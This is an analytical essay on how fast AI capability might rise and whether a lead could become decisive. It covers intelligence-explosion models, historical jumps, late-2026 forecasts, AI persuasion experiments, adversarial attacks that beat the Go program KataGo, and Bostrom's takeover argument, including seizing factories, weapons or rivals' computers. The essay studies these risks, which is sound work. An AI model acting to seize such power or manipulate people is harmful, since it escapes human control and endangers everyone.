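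A single improvement in research tools can also look like the start of a runaway for about a year. Suppose a company follows Jones's model of research, with a crowding exponent of 0.6 and ideas getting harder to find at a rate of 0.5. Its research effort grows 2.5-fold a year, which is just enough to triple its algorithmic efficiency every year. The company then buys an AI tool that triples its research effort overnight but never improves. Progress immediately becomes 1.9 times as fast. But new ideas then become harder to find faster than the company's growing research effort can offset. After one year, progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before the tool arrived, and after two years it is 1.2 times as fast.

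In the first year, this company makes as much progress as it would have made in about 1.6 years at its old pace. That is within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, even though the example has no feedback loop. One year of data at 1.9 times the old pace therefore can't rule out a one-time gain like this.

The example is too pessimistic as a description of Anthropic, because the company's tools did keep improving. The staff polls give a rough idea of whether they improved fast enough. To reach the threshold estimated by Cunningham and colleagues, each point on the index would have to add about 15% to research effort, which would double it every five points, or every two months at 29 points a year. Staff reported that their productivity had doubled over "a few months", which suggests feedback below the threshold, if the points on Anthropic's index are about as large as those on Epoch's. Any exaggeration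 by staff cancels out when we compare two polls, unless they began to exaggerate more or less as the models became more impressive.

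## How sudden would the change be?

A change in AI capability could be "sudden" in at least three senses. Capability could jump far above its earlier trend in a single step. It could rise smoothly, but too fast for governments and other institutions to keep up. Or it could rise inside a few companies for some time before anyone else noticed, so that even a gradual change could take most people by surprise. METR, for example, reported a doubled pace at Anthropic about a year after the acceleration began.

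### Fast and slow takeoff

Researchers call the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence the "takeoff". In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom measures its speed by how long it takes, as *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains. According to the research group AI Impacts, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

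A "slow" takeoff could still be over in a few years. Suppose world output doubles over four years, growing by 5%, 10%, 25% and then 45%, and doubles again in the fifth year. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition and moderate on Bostrom's scale, but most people living through it would call it extremely fast. AI Impacts dates the historical precedents it found for a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense to between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, a period for which estimates of world output are very rough.

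An earlier model by Tom Davidson, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, has a similar timescale. In it, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Davidson thinks "slow" is the wrong word for this. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* agrees, and adds that a smooth takeoff would, if anything, probably finish sooner than one with a jump.

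Economic output can also rise abruptly even when the technology does not improve abruptly, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output, and everything else grows by 3% a year. If AI's output triples every year, it makes up only 7% of the total after four years, but more than half after six and a half. This counts as a slow takeoff. If AI's output grows tenfold every year, the takeoff is fast, because total output has risen by only about a fifth when the first one-year doubling begins. In both cases, AI's output grows at a constant percentage rate.

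People who expect a smooth takeoff argue that a cruder version of a technology usually comes first, and that a cruder AI would already be very useful. The standard counterexample is evolution, because human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans do science. However, evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas AI companies try to make every model useful.

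### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) collected cases that looked like sudden progress to find out how common jumps are. Some cases came from the researchers' own knowledge and searches, and others from people who responded to a bounty. The researchers then looked for historical data to measure each case.

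The researchers measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend the progress came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units, has been rising by 2 units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

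Of the 38 trends they examined, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years, and 12 contained one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
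- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a material that superconducts at unusually high temperatures

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a sudden jump in a technology. Explosives had become roughly four times as powerful for their weight over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful as the best earlier explosives, which AI Impacts counts as about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. They used a newly discovered source of energy, and the American government spent a huge amount on developing them.

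Other jumps came from gradual progress that reached a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. Grace thinks someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted the similar jump that missiles caused. AI research could have a threshold like this if agents improved steadily but could not replace a researcher until they could finish a whole project unaided.

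The size of a jump also depends on which curve describes the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ship size did not keep following the hyperbola. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

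### What the selected cases can show

AI Impacts chose these 38 trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so the 12 it found with jumps give only a loose upper limit on how often similar trends have one. We can't infer the probability of a jump in AI from that figure. The cases show that large jumps happen, and that some followed from steady progress in something people weren't measuring.

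Jumps also seem more common in some measures than in others. AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of the 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six trends that measured how well a product served its main purpose. Six is a small number, but the difference makes sense because a designer can often make one feature much better by sacrificing others. For example, the Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload.

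The two trends that concern AI are the Elo rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in the ImageNet contest up to 2012. Neither contained a jump of ten years or more, but ten years is too high a bar for AI. The winning error on ImageNet fell by 2.4 points in 2011 and by 9.4 points in 2012, when deep neural networks arrived, so by the same method the 2012 result came about three years early. A three-year jump would matter a great deal today. Three years before GPT-6 Astra, the leading model was GPT-4, with a time horizon of about four minutes.

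Grace notes that a jump is often the start of a faster trend. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before its jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. For AI, a lasting change of pace could matter more than the jump itself.

Even if AI improves smoothly, how quickly it goes from ordinary human skill to superhuman skill depends on how widely people's abilities differ. The winning programs in the ImageNet image-recognition contest took only two years to go from the weaker human annotator's level to above the stronger one's. The human range in chess is much wider. A program that gained 50 Elo points a year would need 37 years to go from a beginner's rating of about 1,000 to a champion's of about 2,850.

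### How many years of progress in one?

Davidson and Houlden avoid the problem with the word "takeoff" by estimating how many years of progress at the normal pace an intelligence explosion would produce in one year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they give a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. These figures assume that AI systems can already do all of AI research.

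A year of progress here means the combined gain from better software and more computing power at recent rates. In the explosion, software has to produce the whole gain. If training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, a normal year brings a 15-fold gain. Software alone would have to improve about 3,400-fold to match three such years, and almost 600 billion-fold to match ten.

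The paper's model depends on four main quantities:

1. how much software progress speeds up when AI takes over the research
2. the returns to research, *r*
3. how far software can improve before it reaches its limits
4. how much effort is wasted when many researchers work in parallel

Davidson and Houlden assign a range of values to each and simulate many combinations.

As a simplified example, suppose people had been tripling algorithmic efficiency every year, and automation at first makes progress 16 times as fast, as in the earlier example of a hundredfold larger workforce. If *r* is 0.8, as it was in that example, efficiency rises about 5,000-fold in the first year, which is a little over three years of progress. If *r* is 1.2 and software can improve at most a millionfold, it reaches that limit in about five months, for a total of about five years of progress. If software could improve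 only a thousandfold, the total would be less than three years of progress in both cases.

The limits of software are therefore crucial, but the evidence on them is poor. The authors asked various people how far efficiency could exceed the human brain's, and had others review the answers. In a reply to readers, one of them called these estimates especially speculative and accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation assumes. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely, though it would also include lower limits. The authors describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

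Based on an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a millionfold gain might take a company from 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, to 30 million much more capable ones, thinking 120 times as fast.

In September 2026, the AI policy research organization GovAI published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which defines an explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that automation could add the equivalent of millions of people to frontier AI research, which now employs only thousands.

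*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes one scenario in which a year's worth of advances takes weeks. If it took four weeks, progress would be 13 times as fast as normal, which is faster than making ten years of progress in one year. But the pioneers call an explosion far from certain. Limited computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent it.

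The paper's recommendations mostly address the second kind of suddenness, in which institutions can't keep up. It calls on governments to require safety standards, limit how fast capabilities grow, and work out in advance how to shut down dangerous experiments. If AI made a year's worth of progress every four weeks, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after 26 years' worth of progress, although progress would probably hit some limit first.

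### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted several forecasters to revise their dates. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, published its new forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Christiano gave his a few days later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project then discussed the question with Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil led the work on returns to research described earlier and now works at Google DeepMind.

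| Forecaster | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | End of 2027 | "Likely" |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | End of 2027 | 35–65% |
| Christiano | AI much better than humans at almost everything | November 2027 | About one in three |
| Kokotajlo | Very large gains from software feedback alone | About the end of 2029 | Over 50% |
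| Erdil | Very large gains from software feedback alone | About the end of 2029 | 10–20% |

The AI Futures Project, Christiano and Kokotajlo all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Their forecasts could therefore be wrong if people take them seriously enough to slow it.

Lifland and colleagues define the first milestone in their forecast by a choice. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. They estimate the date in several ways:

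| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulated futures that match METR's assessment | February 2027 |

All four dates depend heavily on data from Anthropic, much of which consists of its staff's impressions, so they are not independent confirmations. The earliest date is the least convincing. To get it, the group ran its older model many times and kept only the runs in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance, so the date rests on a small and unusual share of the model's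 predictions.

In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents gave up on their research questions within hours, although those agents ran on weaker models than Anthropic's best internal ones. When the group also required its model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the model predicted a later date. The group says it doesn't know why its model was wrong.

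In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed. Kokotajlo then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Changing a forecast after surprising evidence is reasonable, but METR's estimate has a wide range. If the true speed-up turns out to be near the low end, these dates should move back again.

Christiano relies less on a model. In lectures that November, he said that any figure for the risk of an AI takeover is a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could supply one (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He argues partly from mathematics, where he thinks AI produced more advances in October 2026 than the field had made in the whole previous decade. He asks what would happen if machine learning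 sped up in the same way (BetaKit, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). He concedes that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but companies are also investing far more in automating it.

The comparison with mathematics shows that AI can overtake human work in a field very quickly, but proofs are much easier to check than open-ended research.

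### Facts and definitions

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree on the factual question of whether feedback would continue for many orders of magnitude before fading if the supply of chips and data stayed roughly fixed. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it would, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated in 2027 or soon after, and thinks the resulting acceleration would quickly remove other weaknesses, such as AI's need for large amounts of data.

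However, Erdil is less of an outlier than the table suggests. His example of an explosion is ten years of progress in six months. Davidson and Houlden give only a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in one year, even after AI research is fully automated. So Erdil's 10–20% for the next three years is at least as high as their estimates would imply, unless full automation within that time is almost certain. Someone could share his doubts about such an extreme explosion and still expect three years of progress in one year.

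Naam's dispute with the AI Futures Project is also factual. They disagree about whether agents improve at real work as fast as they do on benchmarks, and more data from inside companies could settle the question. Such data couldn't settle every disagreement among researchers. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found that the researchers they interviewed agreed that recursive improvement is possible but disagreed about its timing and how to govern it.

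Other disagreements are mostly about words. Christiano's definition, which made "slow takeoff" popular, concerns world output. His recent warning concerns what AI systems can do, so it need not mean he has changed sides. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition because output would not have first doubled over four years. This would be true even if AI capability had risen smoothly.

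His figures for the danger also depend on how careful companies are. He puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. He speaks of "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, but he expects them to take at least some precautions.

### Would anyone notice in time?

The forecasters' surprise is evidence for the third kind of suddenness. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the field closely. Mowshowitz thinks the signs were already visible. Forecasters whose job is to watch for such an acceleration underestimated it while it was happening.

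Outsiders have even less evidence. Anthropic's public models alone did not make clear whether its progress had accelerated. Economic statistics would be even less informative at first, because a sector that grows very fast from a small base hardly affects total output for years. Christiano doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* proposes putting auditors inside AI companies and requiring the companies to report how fast they are progressing and how much of their research AI does. These reports would have to be frequent. A three-month delay between training a model and releasing it normally leaves the public three months behind, but if a year's worth of progress took four weeks, the same delay would leave the public more than three years' worth of progress behind.

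## How much does greater capability help in contests and in the world?

However fast an AI system improves, it affects other people only through results such as a won game, a changed opinion or a working product. The same gain in skill improves results far more in some tasks than in others. This effect is easiest to measure in board games, because programs have been better than every human at them for years.

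### When a small edge decides everything

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen argues that a small advantage over competitors can be worth a lot. For example, a horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of waste from its routes gains a lot on its rivals, because its profit margin may be only a few percent of revenue.

He also works through a chess example. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2882, and the program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If that is its chance of winning each game, it wins 99.8% of five-game matches. An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it isn't the same as a chance of winning, but allowing for draws doesn't change the conclusion. A program that won 88% of its games and drew the rest would also score 94%, and it would fail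 to win the match only if all five games were draws.

A lead of 476 rating points is a large edge, though. A player who wins 55% of games wins a best-of-five match only 59% of the time, but wins about 84% of best-of-101 matches and more than 99.9% of best-of-1,001 matches. A small edge becomes decisive in long matches because there are enough games for luck to average out and only the overall winner gets anything.

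Without a prize for coming first, greater capability has a more modest effect. Branwen points out that an extra 1% a year on the stock market is worth a billionaire's fortune. An investor who earns 7% a year instead of 6% ends up with 60% more after fifty years. For a large fund, that difference is a huge sum, but the investor who earned 6% has still multiplied their money eighteenfold and isn't at risk of being eliminated.

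### Chess without a rook

Chess also gives a rough measure of how far skill can make up for fewer resources. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have built versions that start the game with a piece missing, which chess players call "giving odds". They estimate that if starting without a certain pawn is a handicap of 1, starting without a knight is a handicap of about 3, a rook about 4 and a queen about 8. Against an equally skilled opponent, a player who starts without even a knight normally loses.

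The results come from several matches. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, describes three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a slower match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares long games against club players and masters with fast games against the world's top 50. In the newest contest, reported in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the program gave up its queen and its opponent gave up only a knight.

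| Program starts without | Time per player | Opponent | Program's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Lenderman | 83% |
| Knight | A few minutes | Nakamura | 88% |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 68% |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the top 50 | 75% |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 71% |
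| Queen (opponent without a knight) | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, elite grandmaster | 41% |
| Queen | Very short games | Nakamura | 50% |

Xiong was the only person to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, which offered $300 to the first strong player with a winning record over 30 games. Several other grandmasters failed. The program scored over 86% in its first 300 games with three minutes per player and no extra time per move, mostly against international masters, the rank just below grandmaster.

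People play chess much better when they have time to think. Playing without a rook, the program performed like a player rated about 2909 in the fast games but only 2321 in the long ones. It moved quickly in both, so the extra time helped only its opponents. The difference of nearly 600 points is larger than the usual estimate that people play about 500 points better in long games than in very fast ones.

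Leela Chess Zero estimates that in long games against its engine, a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. If that is right, a 2800-rated player with an extra knight would score about 76%. The knight estimate rests on very few long games, but another match is consistent with it. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman reports that Benjamin, a grandmaster, led 4–3 before the last game, so he could no longer lose the match.

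The program wins by keeping the position complicated. It avoids even exchanges of pieces, because a side one unit behind is better off at 8 against 9 than at 4 against 5. Keeping more pieces on the board also gives its opponents many more chances to make a mistake. In the Jerusalem games, nobody beat it with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with accuracies of 90–92%.

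A large advantage in skill helps little when a side has so few pieces left that it has hardly any choice of moves. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, one reader, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, describes beating the program after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. By the end, the program had so few possible moves that the reader could check each one for danger.

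*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* rightly recommends these games to people who assume the side with more resources always beats the more intelligent one. But the program's developers trained it specifically to beat people, using other programs that imitate human play, and the odds versions had played over a million games by December 2025. An AI system in a new kind of conflict couldn't practise like that unless it had a realistic simulation of its opponents. Both chess players can also see the whole board, so the program never has to spend time or resources finding out what the other side has.

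### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is far better than any human, but it has an exploitable weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and had access to the moves that copy would make in any position. It won more than 97% of its games after training with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

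The attacker loses to human amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. Searching more positions helps KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

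One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

So a player who knows one specific weakness can beat a much stronger opponent that also has more resources. Long matches don't help the stronger side here, because the weaker side can trigger the same fault every time. The earlier calculation, in which more games make the better player's victory nearly certain, assumes that mistakes happen by chance.

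Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice on examples of the trick.** KataGo's developers had added such positions to its training, which stopped the original attacker. A new attacker found a different trick and won 91% of its games against the version from December 2023. Another used a larger ring and won 56% against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched deeply.
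- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the last one still won 42% of its games against a deep search.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers trained a new program with a transformer, the design behind large language models, in place of KataGo's usual network. It lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker.

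The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of its games against the KataGo from the nine-round training when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Learning to stop the attacks found in the nine rounds also took only one-eighteenth as much computation as finding them. But no defence carried over to attacks the program had not yet seen, even to other versions of the ring.

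The attackers had a big advantage, since they could practise for as long as they liked against a program that never changed. An opponent that learned from its defeats would be harder to exploit. But the human expert needed only game records to learn the trick, and people have since used it against several other top programs.

### Why better forecasts run out

A system with superhuman skill at prediction would have an advantage in almost any contest, but some things are very hard to predict for anyone. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny error in the starting measurements keeps doubling. Suppose it doubles every 1.5 days. A forecast is then useful for

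1.5 × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error) days.

Measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely adds 1.5 × log₂ 10, or about five, days to the forecast. A thousandfold improvement adds only 15. In the long tasks discussed earlier, cutting the error per step to a tenth made the feasible task ten times longer, because a mistake ended the task but did not grow. Here the errors keep doubling, so exponential improvements in measurement extend the forecast only linearly. Greater intelligence can't change that unless it finds a way to stop the doubling.

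Chance limits forecasts of human affairs too. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, an event has a 70% chance of happening. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A perfect forecaster says 70% and gets an average score of 0.21, barely better than the 0.22 for someone who says 60%. A single event isn't enough to tell which of the two is the better forecaster.

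The same small difference can still be valuable to someone who can act on it repeatedly. If a betting market sells a ticket for 60p that pays £1 when an event happens, and the event has a 70% chance of happening, the ticket is worth 70p on average. Someone who makes many such bets earns an average of about 17% per bet, until other traders notice and the price rises.

Control can also get around some limits on prediction. Branwen quotes a remark attributed to von Neumann, roughly that people will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A farmer who can't forecast next month's rain can build a reservoir. But this takes land, concrete and permission, so the farmer has replaced a problem of intelligence with one of resources.

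### Persuasion

Persuasion matters more than chess in determining who gains power, because a persuasive system could get people to supply resources it lacks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations.

In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for a second round after about eight hours of coaching. During the coaching,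 they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

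No individual persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average, once the researchers allowed for chance. The best had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with almost 14 for the AI.

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well, whether or not the claims were accurate.

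This may help explain why earlier research found so little benefit from larger models. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), some of the same researchers compared messages from 24 models and found that the best were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. A model that sends only one message can't answer objections or keep supplying new claims. So AI can beat the best human persuaders even if its writing is not much more persuasive per word. Further gains in intelligence might add little unless they also change how people respond to what they read.

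Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6p compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

But the effects faded. Five to ten months after the main experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. An election campaign could time its conversations for the last few days before the vote, but a movement that needed lasting support would have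 to keep talking to people.

To persuade voters, an AI would also have to reach them. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. At those rates, a human campaign that reached twice as many opponents as the AI would win over at least as many. The participants were also paid to take part, and most voters don't volunteer for a 14-minute argument with a stranger. But one company can run millions of AI conversations at once, while good canvassers are scarce. If both sides of a campaign have the same AI, much of the advantage may cancel out, or pass to the company that decides what its models will argue for.

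### Break-ins, software and laboratory work

Small improvements can make a large difference in computer security because an intruder can try many targets and needs to succeed only once. An intruder with a 0.1% chance against each of 500 independent targets gets into at least one of them 39% of the time. With a 1% chance against each, that rises to more than 99%. Defenders can use AI too, and attackers can't exploit a weakness that defenders have already found and repaired.

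The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far models get through simulated attacks on whole computer networks, in which each step depends on the ones before. Newer models have got further than older ones, and the same model gets further when it can use more computation. These practice networks lack much of what protects a well-run company, particularly staff who watch for intruders and can shut them out, so the results don't measure how often such attacks would succeed against an alert defender.

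In ordinary work, by contrast, the slower steps often limit the gains, as Amdahl's law predicts. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and take responsibility for releasing it. Downloads depend on users, who have no more time than before to try new programs.

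Despite these figures, the extra code may still have been useful, since a release can contain more or better features and some software never has public downloads. The limit set by users matters less within an AI company, because a researcher's code can be useful even if it has no customers.

Laboratory work adds steps that happen outside the computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

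So few people finished in either group that the trial can't rule out a useful benefit from AI. It also used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much a novice would gain from the much stronger models of late 2026. Those models might give clearer instructions or diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph, but the novice would still have to learn to handle the equipment and wait for the cells to grow.

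## Would a lead in AI capability become a decisive advantage?

A developer whose AI system far surpasses people would still have to turn that capability into power before it could dominate every other developer and government. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the first project to reach superintelligence might well manage this. If AI capability grows fast enough, a lead of a few months could be enough.

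### Bostrom's argument in four steps

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarizes the chapter in which Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. His wider argument has four steps:

1. The takeoff is fast. This requires feedback strong enough to keep progress accelerating, and rounds of improvement short enough to fit into days, weeks or months.
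2. The leader has no close rival. Its lead has to be long compared with the takeoff, and rivals must be unable to copy its methods in that time.
3. The superintelligence is good at strategy. It needs skill at planning, persuasion, hacking and inventing weapons, as well as at AI research.
4. Whoever controls the system, or the system itself, is willing to use the advantage.

In the historical races Bostrom looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A takeoff that lasted days would therefore probably end before the second project's began. Even if the two takeoffs overlapped, the second project could be far behind when the first reached superintelligence, because progress would be fastest at the end of a takeoff.

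People often don't use the power they have, so a group might not use a decisive advantage. Its members may disagree, or they may refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of ruin. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage to form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. A singleton need not be harmful. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom says it might, for example, prevent one state or small elite from gaining a decisive technological lead and using it against everyone else.

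*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff is circular, since his arguments are plausible only if we already assume that some important part of the takeoff is fast. Models of returns to research avoid this by deriving the speed from measured quantities. But the measurements fall on both sides of the threshold for runaway growth, so the first step, a fast takeoff, is still uncertain.

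### What four months are worth

Suppose a follower is on the same growth curve as the leader, but some months behind. If capability grows exponentially, the leader's capability divided by the follower's is

ratio = 2^(lead / doubling time)

If capability instead approaches a singularity at a finite time, the simplest curve is 1 divided by the time left until then. The follower always has four more months left than the leader, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is (leader's time left + 4 months) / leader's time left.

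| Growth of capability | Ratio for a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1.26 |
| Doubles every four months | 2 |
| Doubles every month | 16 |
| Singularity, leader 12 months away | 1.33 |
| Singularity, leader one month away | 5 |
| Singularity, leader one day away | about 120 |

If one AI developer follows another along the same growth curve, a fixed time behind, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant when growth is exponential but increases without limit as the leader approaches a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives this widening gap as one reason self-improving AI makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that an explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones.

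However, if software can improve only a millionfold, the follower reaches that limit four months after the leader, assuming that nobody interferes, and the ratio falls back to 1. The leader would have an enormous advantage for perhaps a few months, and would have to turn it into something more lasting in that time, such as control of factories, weapons or the follower's computers.

### Why capability is not power

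The ratios also depend on the scale, as they do in chess. Suppose the lead is in algorithmic efficiency, so that the leader can run 16 times as many AI workers per chip. If it owns 5% of the world's AI chips, it can run 80% as many workers as all the world's chips could run with the follower's software. The other developers, using the follower's software on the remaining chips, can run 95% as many. The leader would have slightly fewer workers than its rivals combined, but about 16 times as many as any one rival with a similar number of chips.

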